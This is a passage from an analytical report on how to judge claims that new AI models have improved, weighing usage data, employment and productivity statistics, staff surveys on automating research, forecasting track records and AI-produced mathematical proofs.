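ln(*s*ᵢ/*s*ⱼ) = β(*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ) − γ(*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ) + (ξᵢ − ξⱼ)

Here *s* is market share, *q* is the benchmark score, *p* is the price, and ξ stands for everything else that attracts customers, such as a familiar brand. A positive β means models with higher scores win more customers at the same price. But a high score also brings publicity, which could make β positive even if the score did not predict performance on real work. A study could reduce this problem by using only the choices of customers who had already worked with the models being compared for some weeks.

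### Two records of use

OpenRouter gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, tokens being the small pieces of text that models read and write. According to Aktagon's summary of the study, also titled *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter serves more than 5 million developers and offers over 300 models. The fastest-growing kind of use was agentic, in which models carry out long sequences of actions.

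The investment firm a16z, which produced the study with OpenRouter, reports in *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* that a model's first group of customers can stay with it longer than later groups do. a16z's explanation is that the first group includes people who have finally found a model that fits their needs, while later customers are often experimenting or have already met their needs elsewhere. If this is right, unusually high retention in a launch group is evidence of a new ability, available within months. But people who try a model on its first day may be more committed users in general. Researchers could check whether the same people quickly abandoned other new models, which would show that they don't stay with every new model they try.

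OpenRouter's data leave out people who use a developer's own app and companies that buy access directly from the developer. Its customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch models more often than most users. Token counts also overstate the use of models that write more to do the same job. If customers give two models the same number of tasks, and one uses 10,000 tokens per task while the other uses 40,000, the second accounts for 80% of their combined tokens.

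The Anthropic Economic Index covers only Claude, drawing on conversations in Anthropic's own products and traffic through its own API, the interface other software uses to reach the model. It therefore leaves out users of other models, people who stopped using Claude, and businesses that reach Claude through another company's cloud service. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) began sampling often enough to show hour-to-hour changes and added a label for what each conversation produced. It also reported the first results from a user survey, because the company could see little of what happens after a session ends.

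Two earlier editions use data from before and after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The January report from Anthropic (2026) uses data from November 2025, just before the release, and the March report from Anthropic (2026) uses data from 5 to 12 February. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 at about the same time as the February sample, so a change between the two reports can't be attributed to either model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, use had spread to more kinds of task by February but had become simpler, and people who had used Claude for longer got better results.

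The average task people delegate to AI can get simpler even as models improve, because better models can attract new users with simpler tasks. Suppose 100 people delegate tasks that would each take a person four hours. When a better model arrives, they move on to five-hour tasks, but 100 new users join with one-hour tasks. The average falls from four hours to three, although every established user is delegating longer tasks. Better results among long-term users are also hard to interpret, because people who got poor results may have left.

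Anthropic also estimates Claude's success by asking Claude about the transcripts, so the index's success measure has the usual weakness of an AI grader.

Researchers could best use such data by following the same customers from a month before a model's release to three months after it. They would compare how much work the customers delegate to AI and how much of the result they keep. Anthropic and OpenRouter are well placed to do this, but both profit from AI use, so outsiders would need access to the data.

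### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for AI's effects on employment in records from ADP, a US payroll company. It follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

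The payroll study finds no widespread loss of jobs. But between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines appear mainly in occupations where people use Claude to replace their own effort rather than to support it. This comparison between occupations relies on the Anthropic Economic Index, so the study and the index aren't fully independent sources.

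Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. The dispute is mostly about other ways in which exposed jobs differ from the rest, such as education. The relative decline among young workers in the most exposed group, compared with the least exposed, was 18 percentage points, but it halved to 9 when the researchers controlled for each occupation's share of graduates. The smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect if the pandemic damaged graduates' skills. But if AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect.

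The pandemic also distorted the baseline. Employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. A return to normal could explain 13 of those 30 points, but the other 17 are harder to explain that way, because the decline continued for more than three years after relative employment had returned to its earlier level.

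Lambert and Schindler attribute much of the pattern to remote work, but allowing for remote work in the ADP data reduces the decline only from 18 points to 15. The decline is much smaller in a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 2 points in the survey, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, so the finding is more secure for office work than for the economy as a whole.

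The timing doesn't closely follow the progress of the models. The shortfall reached 15% by July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch, and grew by another 4 points in the next 11 months. Its average growth slowed from 0.47 to 0.36 points a month, although the models were improving faster in the second period. This doesn't rule out AI as a cause, since employers may react late or respond to the capabilities they expect rather than those they have. But nobody can infer how much a model has improved from the size of the shortfall. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that now updates these figures every month, but faster publication won't separate one model's effect from another's.

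Even the direction of a change in employment is ambiguous. If AI lets each worker produce more and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, employment changes in proportion to:

*A*^(ε − 1)

Here *A* is output per worker and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. A 20% rise in output per worker reduces employment by about 9% if ε is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if ε is 1, and raises it by about 10% if ε is 1.5. A very capable model could therefore cause hiring to rise or fall sharply.

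### Wide use and flat earnings in Denmark

Denmark has better records for linking individuals to their use of AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) combined surveys of 25,000 workers at about 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, with monthly government records up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had started chatbot initiatives. Workers reported productivity benefits, and many had new tasks related to AI.

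Humlum and Vestergaard then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among people who adopted AI with the change among those who didn't. If adopters' earnings grew by 5% and other workers' by 4.8%, the estimated effect would be 0.2%. They found effects close to zero on earnings and recorded hours. In another version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they ruled out effects above 2% after two years and found no larger effects among intensive users, early adopters or people in early-career jobs.

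This is strong evidence that chatbots hadn't changed Danish pay or hours much by the end of 2024. It is weaker evidence about productivity, because somebody who finishes a report in half the time may get the same salary and work the same hours. The workers' own accounts of their productivity aren't conclusive either, since the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

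The Danish findings also don't directly contradict the US ones. They cover a different country and an earlier period, and much of the US effect is on people employers never hired. The March 2026 paper's data end fifteen months before it was published, so it can't show the effects of the agents of 2025 and 2026.

### National productivity

US labour productivity (output per hour worked) rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. ChatGPT was released about three years into that seven-year period.

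Productivity growth has not followed the models' progress here either. It was 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, so it was highest before most of the agents that now do long tasks existed. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) suggests that the recent trend could reflect general efficiency gains, better use of existing staff or early effects of AI. The Bureau also lists investment, managerial skill and how fully companies use their capacity as influences on productivity. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) adds that weak hiring may be holding productivity back.

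The imagined model that raised national output per hour by 0.5% would be very hard to find in these figures. If its effect built up over a year, it would add half a point to annual growth, which changed by 1.2 points between 2023 and 2024. Revisions are also large. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its growth figure for the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%, and it will revise the third quarter on 8 December. In an earlier release, the Bureau had reduced its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing output, which raised measured productivity.

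British productivity figures also depend on how hours are counted. *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) reports that output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter than a year before, using a new method that counts fewer hours than the old survey did. British output per hour has grown by 8.8% since 2019, while US growth of 2.2% a year adds up to about 16%. The two figures cover different parts of the economy, but differences in AI capability are unlikely to explain much of the gap, because British companies can buy most of the models that American companies can.

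Usage data can confirm a particular model's gain within months. The useful measures are customer retention, switching between similarly priced models, and how much work established customers delegate to the model and accept. Employment and productivity figures can't confirm such a gain, even when a statistical office publishes them promptly, because employers will have used several models from several companies by the time an effect is large enough to see.

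### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) offers a well-known explanation for why a powerful technology can have small measured effects at first. It argues that a technology with many uses, such as electricity or computing, needs a great deal of supporting investment in new processes, skills and ways of organising work. National accounts mostly leave these investments out because they are intangible.

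For example, a hypothetical company has 100 employees who normally produce $10 million of output a year. In the first year, ten of them stop their usual work to reorganise records, retrain colleagues and redesign jobs around AI. Output falls to $9 million, so productivity seems to have fallen by 10%. The accounts would show no fall if they counted the new processes as $1 million of output. By the third year, all 100 employees are back at their usual work and output is $12 million. Output per employee really is 20% higher, but an economist who divides output by all recorded inputs will attribute too much of the rise to technology, because the new processes are an unrecorded input. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, which gives the curve its J shape.

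Some reports from companies fit this account. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's own staff. By August, interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees, and the same employees produced more as they adopted new tools. But even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so employees had begun building tools to monitor the agents, a kind of investment that national accounts tend to miss.

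Both studies come from a company that sells the product, and interviews with current customers leave out those who cancelled. Producing more code per person also doesn't necessarily lead to more useful software. The studies are better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how much companies gain by removing them.

Small economic effects may instead mean that models have little usable capability. This explanation is simpler, and it is consistent with maintainers rejecting code that had passed its tests. If a model is useful only after two years of reorganisation, a buyer can fairly count that as a limitation. Supporters of the J-curve can also use it to explain missing effects indefinitely, unless they commit to a date by which the benefits should appear.

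Today's weak national figures are consistent with both readings, but the readings differ on how companies that reorganise should perform. If the J-curve explains the small effects, these companies should first fall behind similar companies that bought the same models without reorganising, and then overtake them. If usable capability is small, they should still have no clear lead several years after they finish. Well-managed companies may both reorganise earlier and grow faster anyway, so the best test would compare branches within one large company that chose at random which to reorganise first.

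A company that has already reorganised can also test a single new model much sooner. It could send half of its incoming jobs to the old model and half to the new one, without telling the people who check the work which model did it. It could then compare how much accepted work each model yields per hour of staff time, since a better model may save effort mainly by needing less checking. If the new model does clearly better at this company but other companies see no benefit from it, the likelier obstacle is that they haven't reorganised. If it does no better even here, its higher benchmark scores haven't translated into usable capability for that kind of work.

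## What expert judgement adds

The employees who check the work in such an experiment would be judging something they can examine directly. Companies also ask experts to estimate how much a model helps them and to forecast what it will soon be able to do. Launch documents present all three kinds of judgement as expert opinion, although a person can be good at one and poor at the others.

### Judging work they have checked

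An expert who has checked a piece of work can point to its mistakes, and a second expert can confirm them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to selected partners, describes an exercise of this kind, in which over a dozen specialists tested how much the model could help somebody develop a biological weapon. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for insights that few experts could provide. Anthropic would treat a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of danger from known weapons, and a 4 from at least a third of the experts as a sign of danger from new ones. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Explicit thresholds leave less room to interpret the ratings to suit a conclusion.

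Several of the specialists found the model most helpful in areas they knew least about. One warned that they might have been unable to recognise its mistakes there, so an expert's rating deserves less weight outside their own field. Thorough checking is also slow. An Anthropic user who had Mythos Preview write a technical tutorial asked it twice to check its facts and still found errors, so someone who had only skimmed the tutorial would have thought better of the model.

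Anthropic's early experience with Mythos Preview shows how much checking can change a judgement. In the first weeks, staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up mainly on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

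### A survey of sixteen employees

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. If it decided that the model could, its safety policy would have required a detailed case that the model was safe. Opus 4.6 had reached the limits of most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on asking 16 technical staff in a survey whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given better software and tools around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who had not called it unlikely, partly because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

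The question was partly a forecast, because nobody had seen the improved software. Anthropic's February risk report nevertheless used the survey as its main evidence that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with the survey:

- **Leading wording.** The title named the safety level that the survey was meant to help rule in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".
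- **A coarse scale.** The lowest available answer was "under 50%". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all put it at 1%.
- **Selective follow-up.** Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk.

Selective follow-up biases a result even if nobody feels pressed to change their mind. Suppose five of 16 people believe a model qualifies and eleven don't, but one in five of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. On average, 6.2 people will answer yes, made up of four who believe it and 2.2 who misread the question. Interviewing only those people brings the count down to four instead of five, because nobody speaks to the believer who answered no by mistake. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five people it interviewed hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.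 METR (2026) also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, so the correct total was 15 people, not 16.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating an important field of research. Both sources corroborate the conclusion because leading wording in an Anthropic survey can't affect METR's tests or what outside users notice.

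An example with invented numbers shows how much difference the outside evidence could make. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the model doesn't qualify. The probability of a unanimous no in such a survey might be 0.9 if the model doesn't qualify and 0.6 if it does, which raises the odds only to 6 to 1. The probability of months passing without a credible report might be 0.95 if the model doesn't qualify and 0.1 if it does. That raises the odds further, to 57 to 1, or a probability of about 98% that the model doesn't qualify.

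METR wasn't wholly independent of Anthropic. It used some unpublished material from the company, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it removed nothing. The evidence from public use arrived too late to inform the decision to release the model. METR also pointed out that showing a model can't fully automate research doesn't rule out a dangerous speedup. For example, AI could run all the experiments while people chose the direction.

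### The Mythos Preview surveys

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview generally, so there was no evidence from general public use. In Anthropic's survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its software. Those five made up 28% of the staff surveyed, slightly less than the 31% (five of 16) who first gave such answers about Opus 4.6. The published figure for Opus 4.6 is none out of 16 because Anthropic followed up on the first answers. It didn't do so for Mythos Preview, so the two published results aren't comparable.

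The flat share isn't evidence against a real gain either, because the three-point difference has a standard error of about 16 points. Anthropic relied mostly on its daily use of Mythos Preview, in which the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones.

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with using no AI. The average answer was about fourfold, calculated as a geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a few huge answers than an ordinary average. According to METR (2026), the figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that "productivity" could mean at least four things.

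| Possible meaning | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Faster staff | How many times faster everyone would have to work without AI to be equally useful |
| More staff | How many times larger the company would have to be without AI |
| Speed on current work | How much longer last week's work would have taken without AI |
| Share of the work | How much of the work the AI did |

How much AI speeds up a week's work can differ greatly from how much it increases the value produced that week. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours with AI and finishes an analysis that would have taken 50 hours without it, along with some charts that would have taken 110. That is 160 hours of work, so AI made the current work four times faster. But nobody would have spent 110 hours on the charts without AI. If they are worth only as much as ten hours of ordinary work, the researcher produced 60 hours' worth of value in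 40, a gain of 1.5 times.

Redwood Research estimates what a fourfold gain would imply if it meant faster staff. It assumes that:

speed of AI research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

With the same computing power, a fourfold increase in staff speed makes research about 2.15 times faster. Redwood Research attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times faster. This is close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a dangerous acceleration. The exponents used in this estimate are rough guesses. Redwood Research also considers an exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 for staff speed somewhat plausible, which would make overall progress 1.3 or 2.1 times faster.

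Redwood Research thinks staff speed actually increased by closer to 1.55 times, which by its formula would speed up progress by only about 1.2 times. Anthropic estimates that doubling the rate of progress would take about ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported, whereas under Redwood Research's formula a 5.3-times increase in staff speed would be enough. Either the two organisations disagree sharply about how research works, or the gain staff reported was in something other than their speed. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which, because the company hasn't published the question it asked them.

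METR's own survey supports the suspicion that people often report speed on current work. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about speed and value. The median reported gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on the wording of the question. Even the lower figures may be too high, since developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two measures of value. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

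Comparing a new model with having no AI also reveals little about what it adds to the previous model. In its survey on Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked staff a more useful question, which was how the latest improvement compared with the one before. None of them rated the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 as larger than the step from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. In the later step, the ARC-AGI-2 score rose 31 points, while the SWE-bench Verified score did not change. The staff's answers are modest evidence that the ARC-AGI-2 gain did not reflect an exceptional leap in their own kind of work.

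### How accurate the forecasts have been

Forecasts about AI can be scored once the outcomes are known, and the early record is weak. When Rethink Priorities scored a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

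The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
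|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (school and university subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Anyone who expected AI in general to progress slowly would have been wrong on all four questions, so these aren't independent mistakes. The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than followed. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than a simple extension of the current trend.

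A later group predicted benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who generally expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified (88% against an actual 80.9%). They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half of the actual $30.4 billion.

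Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions had held down the SWE-bench Verified score, because it estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's February 2026 audit found serious faults in about 16% of the benchmark's tasks. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, below the forecast of 88%. To predict a benchmark score accurately, a forecaster has to judge both the test's faults and the models' abilities correctly.

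The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same people repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In spring 2026, it asked them to forecast the length of the longest tasks that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, on METR's measure. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed in May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

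The panel also underestimated progress in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. That October, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most other panellists. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. However, most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on national output or employment.

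Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes underestimates look more common than they are. If someone forecasts a score of 30% for the end of the year and a model reaches 40% in October, the forecast is already known to be too low, whereas a forecast of 95% can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. Some forecasts have also been too high. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their own scenario of very rapid AI development and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75% in July.

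Cotra, who came third among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters and now works at METR, revised a forecast after seven weeks. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast was much too low, and guessed over 100 hours instead. She gave more weight to the model's results on individual tasks than to METR's uncertain estimate, because Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours.

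According to Faisal, by November recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, that length is at the top of Cotra's January range but well below her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR had added longer tasks by then, but she may have raised her forecast too much in March.

Until forecasts of AI progress are more reliable, a surprising score alone is only weak evidence of an artifact. A reader in 2022 might have decided to dismiss any result to which the superforecasters gave less than a 10% chance. That rule would have flagged the Olympiad gold medal as a likely artifact, although the contest uses new problems every year, so memorised answers couldn't explain the result. An unexpected score is still a good reason to check how the test was run.

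### Why many experts can count as few

Experts often follow the same benchmark results, try the same popular models and read one another's posts. If a contaminated benchmark convinces them all that a model has improved, their agreement largely repeats the benchmark's error. Surveying more experts then helps very little. If respondents' errors correlate at 0.5, the 349 people in METR's survey count as fewer than two independent sources.

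There is some evidence of a shared influence in METR's survey. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, and METR tentatively suggests this is because they knew about its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Knowing this may have made their answers more accurate, but it would also mean that one study had influenced a whole group.

Disagreement among experts doesn't prove they are independent. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. But if forecasts of a score range from 15% to 40% and the result is 94%, the forecasters all made the same mistake of forecasting too low, even though they disagreed.

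Some questions require experts to predict each other's opinions. There is no agreed test of artificial general intelligence, so LEAP panellists estimate how likely it is that most of them will one day agree that such a system exists. The question will have a clear answer, but that answer will be another expert opinion. Such results are also easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) includes a comment explaining that the institute had reported one of them as an ordinary probability and later corrected it. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the "rapid" description of AI progress by 2030, which isn't the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

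### Getting more independent answers

The simplest remedy is to collect experts' answers before they see any scores. A company could give staff the new model for two weeks, ask how it compares with the old one on their own work, and only then circulate the benchmark results. It should also ask staff what they had already heard about the model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see feedback from the group and revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Later answers may be more accurate, but only the first are given before the group can influence them, so organisers should publish the first answers too.

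Questions and thresholds should be fixed before the model's release, so that nobody can choose them to suit the result. For staff surveys, METR recommends neutral wording, more respondents, and either an answer option such as "under 1%" or the freedom to give any percentage. It also wants companies to report how long respondents had used the model. If some answers need clarifying, the company should contact all respondents or a random sample of them.

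There is less agreement about whom to ask. Anthropic deliberately included people who weren't heavy users of Opus 4.6, because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity. Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of productivity than from a representative sample, and would like an outside organisation to run the survey. Well-informed people are less likely to misread the question, but they have probably read the same arguments, so a small group of them shouldn't be treated as several independent sources.

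Blind grading keeps specialists' expectations about a new model from affecting how they judge its finished work. A company could choose 100 unpublished tasks before release, run the old and new models on each with the same harness, and show specialists the two results in random order without model names. If the models were equally good, the new one would win about half of the comparisons, with a standard error of five percentage points, so 60 wins would be fairly good evidence of a gain. Some comparisons should use two results from the old model, because any consistent preference there must come from the procedure. Specialists may still recognise a model by its style, so the company should ask them at the end to guess which model produced each result, and treat the grading as not really blind if they are right much more than half the time.

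## Judging two claimed jumps with several kinds of evidence

Few people who read a launch announcement can arrange a blind comparison of the old and new models. They can still take the available evidence in a sensible order:

1. State the claim, including the kind of task and the older model that serves as the comparison. Then write down what an artifact would predict. Leaked answers, for example, predict a rise on old questions and none on new ones.
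2. List the causes that could raise several sources at once, such as one developer, one grader or one harness.
3. Run the old and new models with the same harness and budget.
4. Repeat the comparison on questions that people wrote after both models' training ended.
5. Add a source that the developer can't influence, such as another organisation's unpublished work.
6. Look for a real result, meaning something that people wanted and didn't have before.
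7. Check again after some months, when successors have come out and other people have examined the tests.

The first two steps require no special resources, and they come first because almost any set of results can look like confirmation to someone who chooses the prediction after seeing them. Steps 3 and 4 need access to both models, which outsiders often don't have, and a check that nobody has run isn't evidence against the gain. In the worked example with Bayes' rule, one source that the developer couldn't influence added more evidence than any number of further benchmarks, so a reader with little time should go straight from step 2 to steps 5 and 6.

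### Mathematics from 2025 to 2026

In early 2025, several models had high scores on contests such as the AIME, where graders check only the final number. Models that could reason through competition problems should also have been able to write proofs, while models that had learned ways to reach the right number without a sound argument should have failed at them.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Proof or Bluff?*. Soon after the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), they gave its six problems to leading models and had expert judges mark the proofs. The first models they tested all averaged less than 5% of the points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they added later, got about 25%. The models often assumed what they needed to prove, or generalised from a few small cases. The short-answer scores are still not artifacts, because finding the right number on a new problem is a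 real skill, though a narrower one than "mathematical reasoning".

That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. The problems were new and required full proofs, so they directly tested the weakness that Petrov and colleagues had found. The contest's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs.

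Some of the improvement since spring probably came from the harness. The group behind the USAMO test also gave the July problems to publicly available models, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 31%. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang (2025) had the same model repeatedly criticise and rewrite its proofs, and reported five correct solutions. The contest's coordinators didn't mark these solutions, so the figure is less certain than Google DeepMind's. But the result suggests that the gap between 25% in spring and gold in July overstates how much the models themselves had changed.

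The next claim was a mistake. In October 2025, the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, and Weil deleted the post. Checking the mathematics wouldn't have exposed the error, because a published solution can be correct. Someone had to check whether solutions already existed, which is the kind of alternative explanation that step 1 is meant to catch.

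Benchmark scores kept rising too. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. OpenAI, which makes GPT-6 Astra, had funded FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, and that access may have helped the model. The revision may also have removed faulty problems that no model could have answered, though that could explain only a small part of a 92-point rise.

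Proofs of open problems avoid these doubts. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that OpenAI released on 24 November. The exponent measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. According to the proof, no method can multiply two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices in substantially fewer than about *n*^2.25 arithmetic operations. OpenAI had published a method that achieves this speed in October, and outside researchers have since re-proved that result. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the model can't have reached its answer by repeating the prevailing view.

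Ten days later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The model constructed spaces that are continuously equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but not smoothly equivalent to it. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, verified the main result. The exponent in the matrix case also has a Lean proof.

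The training data could not have been contaminated with answers to these problems, because nobody had written any down. A proof checker also rules out lenient grading, because it accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than its proof. The table compares this kind of evidence with the two earlier results.

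| Possible artifact | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Gold-level Olympiad score | Checked proof of an open problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Possible | Very unlikely, since the problems were new | Impossible, since no answer existed |
| Lenient marking | Unlikely, since a computer checks the answers | Unlikely for Google DeepMind, harder to exclude for OpenAI | Impossible, since Lean checks each step |
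| Generous harness | Possible | Likely | Likely, but the theorem is still true |
| Reporting only successes | Possible | Possible | Likely, but the theorem is still true |

The last two entries in the final column show what the proofs don't establish. A company could try its model on a thousand problems and announce only the two it solved. The theorems would still be true, but a mathematician with one particular problem would have much less reason to expect help from the model. A fair account of the model's ability would include its failures, the amount of computing used and the contribution of the people who chose and framed the problems.

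The proofs also don't show how well models do in other fields. A developer can have a computer check millions of attempted proofs and reward the successful ones, but no program can check decisions in medicine or management so easily. The weaker results on judgement in METR's November tests suggest that this difference matters. The proofs are therefore good evidence about other work that a computer can check easily and reliably, such as parts of programming, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

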